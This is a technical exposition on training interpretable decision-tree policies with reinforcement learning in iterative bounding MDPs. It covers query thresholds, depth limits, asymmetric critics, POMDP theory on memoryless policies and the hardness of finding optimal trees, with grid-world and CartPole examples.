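The best tree in an IBMDP is only the best of those that the available queries can build. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the ideal tree has a single test, x ≤ 0.75. With p = 1, which only lets the agent halve the current range, the agent must first ask whether x ≤ 0.5, and it can test against 0.75 only if the answer is no.

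The result is a tree with two tests and three leaves, two of which hold the same action. If x is evenly distributed, the agent makes an average of 1.5 queries per decision instead of 1, and the extra queries lower its return through ζ and the discount. Under a depth limit of 1, the agent cannot build this tree and has to cut at 0.5. With p = 3, the fractions are ¼, ½ and ¾, so the agent can make the ideal test first.

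A small p can therefore make a tree less accurate as well as larger. When Kohler and colleagues trained classification trees with p = 1, the standard algorithm CART typically reached higher accuracy on the same data because it takes its thresholds from the values that occur there, which allows finer splits.

The limits on each feature matter for the same reason. PPO's CartPole trees grew deeper when Topin and colleagues widened the limits to −10 and 10, and the arithmetic for the pole's angle helps explain why. With the original limits of −0.14 and 0.14 and p = 3, the agent can test the angle against 0.07 in one query. With the wider limits, every threshold it can reach within three queries is a multiple of 20/64, or about 0.31, so it needs at least four queries to place any threshold between 0 and 0.14. Tight limits are an easy way to get smaller trees, but the user must know in advance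 which range of values matters.

### Limiting the depth

Unlike ζ, which affects the average path length, a depth limit caps the longest path and prevents endless querying. On the grid with one discount factor and a limit of one query per move, the one-test tree is the best tree for every ζ above about 0.02. When ζ is above about 0.985, that tree also beats the random policy.

Researchers have used or proposed three ways to impose a limit:

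- **Forbidding further queries.** Topin and colleagues propose making queries unavailable after a set number of steps since the last base action. The forced base action after M queries, which Kohler and colleagues used in 2023, has much the same effect. (They call this a maximum depth of M + 1, while in the usual count of tests it is M.)
- **Penalising them.** In their 2026 reproduction of the CartPole experiments, Kohler and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for every query beyond the limit.
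- **Ending the episode.** They also tried stopping the episode when the agent made too many queries in a row.

Only the first option strictly limits the tree, but it makes the available actions differ between states. A 2026 paper avoided it to keep to the standard definition of an MDP, in which every state offers the same actions.

The penalty leaves some room for deeper trees. In CartPole, an extra query before every push would cancel the reward of 1 for each step, so it would not be worthwhile. But an extra query in a rare emergency loses only 1 point and could save many. Ending the episode after one query too many is a harsh punishment in CartPole, where every further step earns a reward. In a task like PrereqWorld it would have the opposite effect, since the agent could use the extra query to escape the remaining negative rewards.

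A limit on queries also makes the problem finite. After M queries, there are at most (2np)ᴹ different sets of bounds, because the agent chooses among np queries each time and each query has two possible results. For CartPole with p = 3, this maximum is 24² = 576 when M = 2 and 24³ = 13,824 when M = 3.

### Reading the number of queries from the bounds

All three methods depend on how many queries the agent has made since its last base action. If the policy cannot observe this number, it may have to choose the same action whether or not it has a query left, because the bounds can be the same in both cases. One remedy is to add a counter to the observation. Kohler and colleagues proved in 2023 that the counter is unnecessary if p + 1 is prime, because the bounds already determine the count.

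The proof looks at the width of the interval for one feature, with the full range scaled to 1. Each query on that feature multiplies the width by h/(p + 1), where h is a whole number from 1 to p. After i queries, the width is

(h₁ × h₂ × … × hᵢ)/(p + 1)ⁱ.

Suppose that a different series of j queries, with j greater than i, led to the same width. Multiplying both sides by (p + 1)ʲ and cancelling gives

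(p + 1)ʲ⁻ⁱ × (h₁ × … × hᵢ) = h′₁ × … × h′ⱼ.

The left side is divisible by p + 1, so the right side must be too. But a prime can divide a product only if it divides one of the factors, and every factor on the right is smaller than p + 1. So the two widths cannot be equal. Each width corresponds to exactly one number of queries, and adding these numbers over all the features gives the total.

With p = 1, every query halves the width of one feature's interval, so Kohler and colleagues count the queries by adding up log₂(1/width) over the features. If one interval has width ¼ and another ½, the agent has made 2 + 1 = 3 queries.

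The result fails whenever p + 1 is not prime. In that case p + 1 = a × b for two smaller whole numbers, and the agent can reach the bounds 0 to 1/(p + 1) either with one query or with two, cutting first at the fraction a/(p + 1) and then at b/(p + 1) of the remaining interval. For example, the 2021 setting for CartPole was p = 3, which makes p + 1 equal to 4. An agent that knows a feature lies between 0 and 0.25 may have tested it against 0.25 directly, or against 0.5 and then 0.25. Under a depth limit of 2, it could make another query in the first case but not in the second, even though the bounds are the same. The values p = 1, 2 and 10 avoid this problem because p + 1 is prime.

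The proof also assumes thresholds are fractions of the current interval. If thresholds are fixed, as in the grid, repeating a query leaves the bounds unchanged, so limiting the number of queries requires a separate counter.

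## How are standard deep RL algorithms changed to learn such a policy?

Masking the base state guarantees a tree, but it undermines the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(o′, a′). After a base action, the next observation o′ is always the root observation, so, as Topin and colleagues point out, the second term contains no information about where the action has taken the agent.

In the grid world, this means Q-learning can prefer one direction only by chance. All four moves earn 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, so the reward doesn't depend on the direction either. If the agent knows only that x ≤ 1, moving right and moving left both earn 0 and lead to the root observation, so they have the same target. If it knows that x > 1, it may or may not be in the goal cell, but the average reward is again the same for every move. Q-learning can learn slightly more in CartPole, because a push that ends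 the episode has no next state and so gets a lower target. But a push that tilts the pole dangerously without ending the episode gets the same target as a safe one.

### A tree agent and a leaf agent

Topin and colleagues derive their solution by dividing the work between two imaginary agents. The tree agent chooses the queries and decides when to stop. The leaf agent then chooses a base action, using only the bounds the tree agent has collected.

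The leaf agent's experience consists of a leaf, a base action, a reward, the next leaf, and so on, with no queries in between. Its target is

r + γ_b max Q_leaf(o_leaf, a′),

where o_leaf stands for the bounds at the next leaf and a′ runs over the base actions. This is ordinary Q-learning with the next leaf in place of the root. The bounds at that leaf reflect new queries, so they do contain information about where the last move took the agent.

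For the tree agent, each trip from the root to a leaf is a complete episode. It can make a query or take a special action, "stop". The target for a query is

ζ + γ_w max Q_tree(o′, a′),

where a′ runs over the queries and "stop". Stopping ends the episode, so its target is only the immediate reward, which is the leaf agent's own estimate of what it can earn from there:

max Q_leaf(o, a′).

The tree agent learns to make queries that lead to bounds where the leaf agent predicts a high return. It never receives a reward from the task itself. In UTree, an older method that grows a tree during learning, a rule for splitting leaves takes the place of the tree agent, and the rest of the algorithm corresponds to the leaf agent.

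### One Q-function with two targets

The tree agent doesn't need to learn the value of "stop", because it always equals the leaf agent's highest Q-value at the same bounds. Once that value takes the place of "stop", one Q-function covers only queries and the other only base actions, so a single function Q(o, a) can hold both. It has two targets:

- **After a base action:** r + γ_b max Q(o_leaf, a′), with a′ running over the base actions.
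- **After a query:** ζ + γ_w max Q(o′, a′), with a′ running over all actions.

Queries keep the standard target, and the only change is that the target for a base action skips ahead to the next leaf, meaning the next bounds at which the current greedy policy would take a base action.

Skipping ahead makes the agent's estimate of later rewards ignore the penalty ζ and discount γ_w for all future queries. Within one trip, the agent still weighs both against the benefit of another query. The error is usually small with γ_w = 1 and ζ = −0.01, but with γ_w = 0.99, each skipped query should have reduced the value of everything after it by 1%.

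The algorithm must also search for the next leaf, because the agent explores during training and its actual next steps may differ from the greedy policy's. The search starts from the root in the new base state, looks up the best action, works out the result if that action is a query, and repeats until the best action is a base action. Topin and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the computation time. The search never ends if the current policy would query forever.

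### A second Q-function that sees the base state

The greedy policy is deterministic, so the base state at the root determines the path through the tree and the leaf where it ends. A function that receives the base state can therefore learn the value of that leaf, and the algorithm no longer has to simulate the path.

Topin and colleagues add such a function and call it the omniscient Q-function. Later papers write it as U, so U(s, o, a) is the value of action a when the base state is s and the bounds are o. Queries and base actions now share one formula:

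y = r + γ U(s′, o′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(o′, a).

For a query, r is ζ and γ is γ_w. For a base action, r is the task's reward and γ is γ_b. Training moves both Q(o, a) and U(s, o, a) towards y.

The action a* has to come from Q, even though U has more information. If it came from U, it could differ between base states that have the same bounds, and y would be the value of a policy that no tree can represent. Q doesn't take the base state as input, so it can only learn the average of y over the base states encountered with the same bounds.

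U also propagates rewards faster. Without it, a reward earned at a leaf propagates to the root one level at a time, through separate updates. But the consequences of a base action depend only on the base state, because the action erases the bounds. A network that receives the base state can therefore apply what it learns about a base action at one leaf to every other node.

The new target also restores the missing query costs. After a base action, a* is usually the first query at the root, and U's value for that query includes ζ and γ_w.

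### Two updates in the grid world

Suppose that γ_b = 0.99, γ_w = 1 and ζ = −0.01, and that training has produced the following values (all invented). Each row shows the action with the highest Q-value at those bounds.

| Bounds | True cell | Best action | Q | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | top left | query x ≤ 1 | 42 | 43 |
| root | top right | query x ≤ 1 | 42 | 48 |
| x ≤ 1 | top left | right | 40 | 44 |
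| x > 1 | top right | down | 50 | 49 |

Q is 42 in the first two rows because it depends only on the bounds. U differs because the top-right cell is closer to the goal.

The agent is in the top-left cell at the root and asks whether x ≤ 1. It receives a reward of −0.01 and learns that the answer is yes. At the new bounds, "right" has the highest Q-value, and its U-value in this cell is 44. The target is therefore −0.01 + 1 × 44 = 43.99. With a learning rate of 0.1, the query's Q-value rises from 42 to 42.20, and its U-value rises from 43 to 43.10.

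**Updating a base action.** The agent now moves right, receives a reward of 0, and arrives in the top-right cell with its bounds reset. At the root, the query has the highest Q value, and its U value in the new cell is 48. The target is therefore 0 + 0.99 × 48 = 47.52. Q for moving right when x ≤ 1 rises from 40 to 40.75, and U rises from 44 to 44.35.

If the agent had moved left instead, it would have hit the wall and stayed in the top-left cell. The table compares the targets for the two moves under each method.

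| Move from the top-left cell | Ordinary target | Target from the simulated next leaf | Target from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 41.58 | 49.50 | 47.52 |
| Left | 41.58 | 39.60 | 42.57 |

The ordinary target is 0.99 × 42 in both cases. Both of the modified targets favour moving right.

### The three versions

Topin and colleagues applied these changes to DQN, PPO and episodic control. In each version, one model receives only the bounds and chooses the actions, while a second model receives the full IBMDP state and helps with training. Tree extraction uses only the first model.

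| Version | Receives only the bounds | Receives the base state and the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-network, which chooses actions | second Q-network, which supplies targets |
| PPO | policy network | critic |
| Episodic control | nearest-neighbour estimate of Q | nearest-neighbour estimate of U |

The DQN version uses a "dueling" network, which separately estimates the value of a situation and the relative merit of each action, then combines them. In CartPole, the Q-network receives the eight bounds, and the second network receives all 12 numbers. Topin and colleagues gave the networks two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for a million episodes. The share of the agent's actions that were random fell from 50% to 5% over 200,000 steps.

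Kohler and colleagues (2026) wrote out this algorithm in full. Their version takes the target values from an older copy of U, which it refreshes at intervals, as standard DQN does with its own network to keep the targets stable. (Two misprints in their pseudocode matter to anyone implementing it. The best action a* has to come from the next observation, where they print the current one, and the copy to refresh is that of U, where they print Q.)

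PPO needs less change because it already has a separate critic. The policy network receives the bounds, and the critic receives the full state. PPO uses the critic to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Topin and colleagues gave each network two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks must not share layers, because a shared layer that processed the base state would leak it to the policy.

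The episodic control version uses no neural network. It averages over the nine most similar stored experiences in CartPole and PrereqWorld, and over two on the pothole road. The original algorithm updates a stored value only when a new result is higher, which makes sense in a deterministic task because the agent can repeat its best result. In a masked IBMDP, the same action at the same bounds can have good or bad results depending on the hidden base state, so the highest result may reflect luck. Topin and colleagues therefore replaced this rule with the usual gradual update.

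They also gave the two estimates different learning rates, which in CartPole were 0.3 for U and 0.01 for Q. U needs to learn faster because Q learns from U's values. To choose the rates, they worked down a list from 1 to 0.001, keeping U two places ahead of Q, until training converged.

### The same idea in robotics

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) had already developed this arrangement for robots in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*. They trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up and push a block. The simulator provides the exact position of every joint and of the block, but a real robot has only a camera, so they gave the critic the simulator's full state and the policy only images. The critic isn't needed after training, so the policy could run on a real robot. They also varied the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator, and the policy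 then worked on the real arm without any real-world training data.

Researchers call this asymmetric reinforcement learning because the two models receive different information. Topin and colleagues do not mention this connection, which Kohler and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

The robot's critic learns faster because it doesn't have to process images. In an IBMDP, the policy's input is already a short list of numbers, and the critic benefits mainly because it still receives the agent's actual state after the bounds reset.

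### Asymmetric Q-learning

In 2022, Baisero, Daley and Amato, in *Asymmetric DQN for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of this approach for Q-learning. They considered agents that remember their whole history of actions and observations. Kohler and colleagues (2026) adapted the tabular algorithm to agents without memory. It keeps one table for Q and one for U, and each step goes as follows:

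1. Take the action with the highest Q(o, a), or occasionally a random one.
2. Record the reward r, the next state s′ and the next observation o′.
3. Find the action a* with the highest Q(o′, a).
4. Compute y = r + γ U(s′, o′, a*).
5. Move U(s, o, a) towards y at one learning rate, and Q(o, a) towards y at another.

This is the 2021 method with tables instead of networks. After training, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value for each set of bounds.

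Baisero and colleagues prove that their version, with full histories, converges to the best possible policy. The proof requires that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and that Q always equal the average of U over the possible hidden states. To keep this equality, the algorithm multiplies each update of Q by the probability of the current hidden state given the history. For example, if the history leaves two equally likely states, each update of Q is halved.

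An agent learning from experience does not normally know this probability, so Baisero and colleagues describe the tabular algorithm as mainly conceptual. Their deep version drops the factor and loses the guarantee. The proof does not cover IBMDPs anyway, because it assumes that Q depends on the full history. A history determines how likely each hidden state is, regardless of the agent's later policy. When Q depends only on the bounds, those probabilities depend on the agent's policy, which changes during training.

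### The policy gradient with a full-state critic

Actor-critic methods have firmer support. Kohler and colleagues (2023) show that the policy gradient theorem, the standard formula for improving a policy by small steps, still holds when the policy receives only the bounds. If J is the expected return and θ stands for the policy's parameters, then

∇J = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ ∇ log π(a | o) × Q^π(s, o, a) ].

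Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a at bounds o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely. Q^π is the true value of the action under the current policy, given the full state. E averages over the states the policy visits, weighting later visits less, and over the actions it takes there.

An IBMDP is an MDP, so the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The theorem requires the policy's probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters, but it doesn't require the policy to use every part of the state.

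If the policy is a table with one adjustable score for each action at each set of bounds, the gradient for a score is the action's advantage, summed over all the base states that share those bounds and weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes the action there. In the grid, the bounds x ≤ 1 cover the two cells on the left. Moving right is useful in both. Moving down is useful in the top-left cell but hits the wall in the bottom-left one, so its total advantage is lower. The policy therefore learns to move right, even though it has no information about which of the two cells the agent is in.

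PPO doesn't follow this gradient exactly, with or without the mask, because of how it limits each update. Kohler and colleagues therefore also tested an asymmetric version of TRPO, an older relative of PPO whose updates do follow an uphill direction computed from the formula. Even then, the theorem doesn't cover how good the tree will be after the user replaces the random policy with its most probable actions.

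### What the critic has to see

Giving a critic the state can go wrong when the policy has a memory. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, illustrate this with a game called Heaven-Hell. An agent comes to a fork with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. It can't tell which is which unless it first visits a priest elsewhere in the corridor. The state consists of the agent's position and the location of the good exit.

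An agent at the fork is in a better position if it has already visited the priest. The state is the same either way, so a critic that receives only the state has to give both situations the same value, which can't reflect the benefit of the visit. In Baisero and Amato's experiments, agents with such a critic never learned the game. The only method tested that succeeded gave the critic both the state and the history.

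The problem is also mathematical, because defining a state's value requires averaging over the histories that could have led to it. Those histories have different lengths, and without a fixed time step they have no well-defined probabilities. Baisero and Amato conclude that the value is generally ill-defined, so a critic trained to estimate it has no stable target.

A policy without memory avoids this, because its next action depends only on the current observation. The value of a state is then well defined as long as the state determines how likely each observation is. That value can still be biased. Baisero and Amato give an example with two permanent states, good and bad. The good state always produces the observation "good", while the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent repeats the observation as its action and earns 1 whenever it chooses "good".

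Suppose the two states are equally likely at the start, γ is 0.9, and the first signal is "good". The chance that the state is good is now 2/3. A good state is worth 10 and a bad one 5, so the average from a state-only critic is 8.33. The true value is 8.5, because the agent has already seen the "good" signal and is certain to earn 1 on this step. The critic's average is lower because it still includes the chance that a bad state shows a "bad" signal.

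An IBMDP has neither problem, because the policy has no memory and the observation is part of the state. The full state therefore determines what the policy observes, so the critic's value is well defined and unbiased.

This is true only if the critic receives the bounds as well as the base state. The top-left cell before a query and the same cell after it share a base state, but the policy behaves differently in each. A critic that received only the base state would be in the same position as the critic in Heaven-Hell, unable to credit a query for its benefit. (The PPO pseudocode by Kohler and colleagues writes the critic as a function of s alone, but their text makes clear that it receives both.)

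Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, that a critic doesn't need the full history if it receives the state and the internal memory the policy uses to choose its actions. In an IBMDP, the bounds serve as that memory. They record what the agent has learned since its last base action, and they are the policy's only input.

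### What the method requires

Neither the wrapper nor the update rule needs a known model. Kohler and colleagues (2026) correct Vos and Verwer (2024) and Laforest and colleagues (2025) for saying that the method needs one. The target y uses a reward and next state that the agent has just experienced, along with the algorithm's own estimates, but no transition probabilities or reward formula. Even the version that simulates the path to the next leaf doesn't have to predict what the base task will do, because it only compares known features with thresholds.

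A model is needed only for exact calculations. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues used one to compute the policy gradient without error, so they could find out which approximations were causing training to fail.

The method needs access to the base state during training, both to answer queries and as an input for the critic. This requirement is much easier to meet than in robotics, where the full state may be unavailable outside the simulator. An IBMDP hides the base state only to force the policy into the form of a tree. When the finished tree controls the original task, it reads the features directly and needs only those in its tests.

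## Why does hiding the state make the problem hard?

Topin and colleagues hid the base state from the policy, which turned the task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a kind of problem that researchers had studied for decades. A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. It adds a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.

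In a masked IBMDP, the hidden state is the base state together with the bounds, and the agent observes only the bounds. The state therefore fully determines the observation. Queries need no special treatment, since a POMDP doesn't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information.

A policy that depends only on the current observation is called memoryless. Trees correspond to deterministic memoryless policies, so finding the best tree in an IBMDP means finding the best deterministic memoryless policy of its masked version. Kohler and colleagues made this connection in 2026 and noted that it was missing from the original paper and its successors. It means that a large body of older theory applies, and much of that theory is discouraging.

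### Why memory is not an option

The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on everything the agent has seen and done. The agent can store that history or condense it into a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the history. The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards, so standard RL can treat it as an ordinary state.

On the grid, an agent with a belief state doesn't need queries. It starts with a probability of ¼ for each cell. Moving right takes it to the top-right cell from either cell in the top row, and to the goal from either cell in the bottom row, so the top-right cell and the goal now each have a probability of ½. If it then moves down, it is certain to be in the goal. Going right once and then down forever earns about 98.8 on average. The one-test tree earns 73.89 with ζ = 0.5 and a single discount factor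 of 0.99, the setting for all the grid figures below unless stated otherwise.

But no single tree can represent this policy, because it takes different actions at the same root observation.

### What an observation is worth

Without memory or beliefs, a learning algorithm has to assign values to the observations themselves. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed this definition:

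V^π(o) = Σ P^π(s | o) V^π(s).

The sum runs over the hidden states s. V^π(s) is the ordinary value of s under the policy π, and P^π(s | o) is the long-run fraction of the agent's visits to observation o in which the hidden state is s.

The definition assumes that these long-run shares don't depend on where the agent starts. This assumption can fail on the grid, where an agent that always moves right stays in its starting row forever. The long-run average can also differ from the average over starting cells. An agent that follows the one-test tree soon reaches the goal and stays there, so the definition gives the root observation the goal cell's value, 74.87. Kohler and colleagues adopt the definition but calculate their grid returns from the starting cells, which gives 73.89.

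The policy appears twice in the formula because changing an action changes the values of the hidden states, as in any MDP, and also how often the agent is in each of them. In an ordinary MDP, an improvement in one state never lowers the value of another, so an algorithm can improve the states in any order or all at once. Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee is lost when the value being improved also depends on how often the agent is in each hidden state.

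The grid shows how harmful this can be. Suppose the agent follows the one-test tree but considers skipping the query once, going straight down, and then returning to the tree.

| True cell | Query first, as in the tree | Down once, then the tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 74.87 | 75.13 | +0.25 |
| Top right | 73.88 | 74.13 | +0.24 |
| Top left | 72.91 | 73.15 | +0.23 |
| Bottom left | 73.88 | 73.15 | −0.74 |

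At the root, going down is better than querying in every cell except the bottom-left one, where the agent hits the wall. The better action on average therefore depends on how often the agent is in that cell when it reaches the root. The two actions are equal when the agent is there on about a quarter of its visits to the root, but under the tree that share soon falls to almost zero. An algorithm that compares the two averages will therefore replace the query with "down".

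A memoryless policy can't go down just once, though. It goes down every time, so the tree collapses into a single leaf with an average return of 49.75. Half of all episodes end up stuck in the bottom-left cell, which changes the averages again. As long as the policy still moves right when x ≤ 1, making a query now looks better than going down, with averages of about 99 and 50 respectively. The algorithm puts the query back, and the cycle can repeat.

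More generally, Kaelbling (1996) notes that each new policy changes the transition probabilities between observations, so a policy that was an improvement under the old probabilities may not be one under the new ones.

A full-state critic doesn't prevent this error. At best, it would learn the exact value for each hidden state. The table already contains those exact values, and the error arises when the algorithm averages them.

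The trap is much weaker if queries are not discounted and ζ is −0.01. Skipping the query then gains only 0.01 in three of the cells and loses 0.98 in the bottom-left one, so querying looks better once that cell makes up more than about 1% of visits. Occasional random moves to the left can be enough to reach that share.

In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent explores, provided it tries every action in every state often enough. Singh and colleagues prove that in a POMDP, Q-learning with a fixed exploration policy still converges, but to values that depend on how often that policy visits each hidden state. Two users who explore differently can therefore get different trees from the same task, even with unlimited data.

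### No policy is best everywhere

Every finite MDP with discounted rewards has a policy that gives each state its highest possible value. Singh and colleagues use a small example to show that this isn't true of observations in a POMDP. The agent chooses once between two actions. One earns 100 and then loses 100 on the next step, while the other loses 100 and then earns 100. The two intermediate states look identical.

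Because of discounting, the first observation is worth more if the agent takes the gain before the loss. But the second observation then always precedes a loss, so its value is low. If the agent takes the loss first, the first observation is worth less and the second is worth more. No policy, random or deterministic, gives both observations their highest value.

The same can happen with hidden states. If two of them share an observation but need different actions, any choice sacrifices one of them. Kohler and colleagues give an example from the grid: an agent in the top-right cell that has made no queries. A policy that always goes down is worth 99 there, and the one-test tree only 73.88. The tree is better overall because always going down never reaches the goal from the left column. (They present this as a case of the result about observations, but it concerns a single hidden state.)

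To define the "best" policy, we therefore have to combine the values into one number. Singh and colleagues recommend the average reward per step, ρ. The average of the observations' values, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, is W = ρ + γW, because moving one step forward doesn't change the long-run distribution. So W = ρ/(1 − γ), and the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest W.

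Policies in an IBMDP can also be ranked by their expected return from the start of an episode, so the best tree is well defined. But the algorithm can no longer find it by improving the policy at each observation separately.

### When a random policy is better

Singh and colleagues also show that a memoryless agent may do better by acting at random. In their example, two hidden states give the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The correct action is different in the two states.

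A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so it is right at most once and then wrong on every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing the action by coin toss on every step earns 0 on average. An agent with enough memory to alternate between the actions earns at least 8, and one that sees the state earns 10. The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to R.

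On the grid, the coin toss between right and down earns 98.27, also far more than the one-test tree. Kohler and colleagues conclude that policy-gradient methods are in principle a poor choice for learning trees, because they search among stochastic policies. If such a method finds the coin toss and the user then keeps only the most probable action, the policy becomes a single leaf that earns 49.75.

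It is less clear how often random policies outperform deterministic ones in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, note that several studies found random memoryless policies better than deterministic ones, but that more recent experiments cast doubt on this as a general rule. They think the answer depends heavily on what the observations reveal.

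### Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy of a POMDP is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities and rewards are fully known. A short construction shows why. It starts from a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", where the aim is to assign true or false to each letter so that every clause holds. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

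In the POMDP version of the puzzle, each episode draws a clause at random and shows the agent its letters one at a time, without revealing which clause it is. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each letter. If an answer satisfies the clause, the agent earns 1 and the episode ends. If all three answers fail, it earns nothing.

A deterministic memoryless policy always gives the same answer for the same letter, so it defines a complete assignment. It earns an average of exactly 1 only if that assignment solves the puzzle. A fast algorithm for finding the best such policy would therefore solve these puzzles quickly.

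Kohler and colleagues add that trying every policy is impractical, because the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. The grid has six actions (four moves and two queries) and nine observations, since each of the two coordinates can have the bounds 0–2, 0–1 or 1–2. That makes 6⁹ = 10,077,696 policies.

Most of the ten million policies are duplicates. Two-thirds of the policies move at the root observation, so their actions at the other eight observations never matter and each is a single-leaf tree. Only one in 108 is a best one-test tree, testing either x or y. The policies that never repeat a query along a branch produce just 804 different trees.

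### Does the hardness apply to IBMDPs?

Littman's theorem suggests that learning trees may be hard but doesn't prove it, because the theorem concerns POMDPs in general and masked IBMDPs are a special kind. Some special kinds are much easier. For example, an ordinary MDP is a POMDP in which the observation reveals the whole state, and Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that efficient algorithms exist for MDPs.

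Some of the known difficulties with POMDPs apply only partly to iterative bounding MDPs. Kaelbling warns that even the best memoryless policy can perform very poorly. In her example, an agent is trying to reach a printer, and every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average.

An agent in an IBMDP is better off because it can keep making queries until it knows enough to act. If queries are unlimited and carry no penalty or discount, a tree can come as close to the best policy for the base task as its thresholds allow. The one-test tree on the grid matches that policy exactly. Under these conditions, random policies have little or no advantage, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one. Random policies become attractive when queries are penalized or limited.

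A separate result does prove that IBMDPs are hard in the worst case. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) studies how to identify an unknown object with the fewest yes-or-no tests on average. This problem can be written as an IBMDP. Each object is a base state, each test is a feature with the value 0 or 1, and each base action names an object and ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right name and a small penalty for each query. If the penalty is small enough, the best policy names every object correctly with the fewest queries on average, so it is the optimal tree for the original problem. Any method that always found the best tree in an IBMDP quickly would therefore solve this NP-complete problem quickly too.

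This hardness, however, comes from the number of possible bounds and has little to do with hiding the state. The base task in the construction is pure classification, where hiding the state does no harm, and the masked problem is itself an ordinary MDP over the bounds. Each feature can be untested, known to be 0 or known to be 1, so 20 features give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. An algorithm that is efficient relative to the number of states doesn't help when there are so many.

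In distillation, finding the smallest tree that reproduces an expert's actions is also NP-hard. CART avoids this difficulty only because it doesn't guarantee the best tree, so NP-hardness is a weak argument for preferring distillation.

It is also less of an obstacle for the small trees that people can read. *Proper decision trees* (2025) stresses that the classical result is about finding the smallest optimal tree, as opposed to the best tree of a fixed size. With a fixed depth, the number of possible trees grows only as a power of the number of queries. CartPole with three thresholds per feature has 12 queries and two pushes:

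- A tree of depth 1 or less is one of 2 leaves or one of 12 × 2² trees with a single test, which makes 50.
- For depth 2 or less, the total is 2 + 12 × 50² = 30,002.
- For depth 3 or less, it is 2 + 12 × 30,002², or about 10.8 billion.

Testing all 30,002 trees for ten episodes each would take about 300,000 episodes, or at most 60 million steps. That is far more than the 1 million steps Kohler and colleagues used to train their modified DQN, but it is manageable for a simulation as simple as CartPole. The scores would be noisy, but the best trees could then be tested for longer. At depth 3, testing every tree is no longer realistic.

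So if RL fails to find a good tree of depth 1 or 2, the difficulty of the search is probably not the only reason. The shifting averages are another, because they can mislead an algorithm even when there are only a few hundred trees to choose from.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to typical tasks. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. Q-learning often has trouble finding them, but Sarsa(λ), a related method that relies more on the rewards the agent actually collects over several steps, often does very well.

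### What newer POMDP research offers

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why a critic that sees the state can help. It derives an upper limit on the critic's error. If the critic receives only the agent's own information, the limit includes a term for aliasing, which occurs when that information leaves out something relevant from the history. More training data does not reduce this term, which depends on the gap between what the full history implies about the hidden state and what the agent's current information implies. The limit for a critic that also sees the state has no such term.

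The gap can be large in an IBMDP, since every base action erases the bounds. The theorem therefore supports the full-state critic that Topin and colleagues chose in 2021. But the theorem applies to policies that assign a probability to every action, and it compares them with the best policy that uses the same information, which need not be deterministic. Like the policy gradient theorem, it gives no guarantee for the tree that the user extracts. Lambrechts and colleagues also warn that the critic's estimates depend on the hidden state, so a policy without access to that state may fit them less well.

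Kohler and colleagues did not test these algorithms, which they consider impractical because the algorithms require an estimate of how often each candidate policy visits each hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues describe a way to sample from this distribution without estimating all of it. They run the policy, stop at a random time, and use the state it has reached. With γ = 0.99, each sample takes about 100 steps, which is a lot of computation but may be feasible in a fast simulator.

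The method of van Zuijlen and Antunes deals directly with the shifting averages. It gives the agent a separate memoryless policy for each time step of an episode and changes only one policy at a time. A change at step t alters how likely each hidden state is at later steps and how much each action is worth at earlier ones, so the method updates the affected probabilities and values before making the next change. It works forwards through the episode and then backwards to minimize recalculation. The return never falls, and the method stops when no change at a single time step would raise it.

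The result is not a tree, because the agent can use the time step as memory and act differently on the same bounds at different times. On the grid, it could go right at step 0 and down at every later step, without making any queries.

One could adapt the idea by changing the action at one set of bounds at a time, for the whole episode, and keeping the change only if the total return rises. This would prevent the one-test tree from collapsing to a single leaf, but it could still get stuck. Suppose queries are undiscounted, ζ is −0.01, and the policy moves right at every set of bounds. Adding a query at the root lowers the return by 1, because the agent moves right whatever the answer. Changing the move after x > 1 has no effect, because the agent never makes the query. The policy has to change in both places before the return improves.

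In robotics, a common approach is to train a teacher that sees the full state, then train a student that sees only part of it to imitate the teacher. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) shows how this fails in a game with two doors. Opening the correct door earns 1, opening the other earns nothing, and listening subtracts 0.1 but reveals which door is correct. The teacher already sees which door is correct, so it never listens. A student that copies it learns to pick a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, when listening first would earn 0.9.

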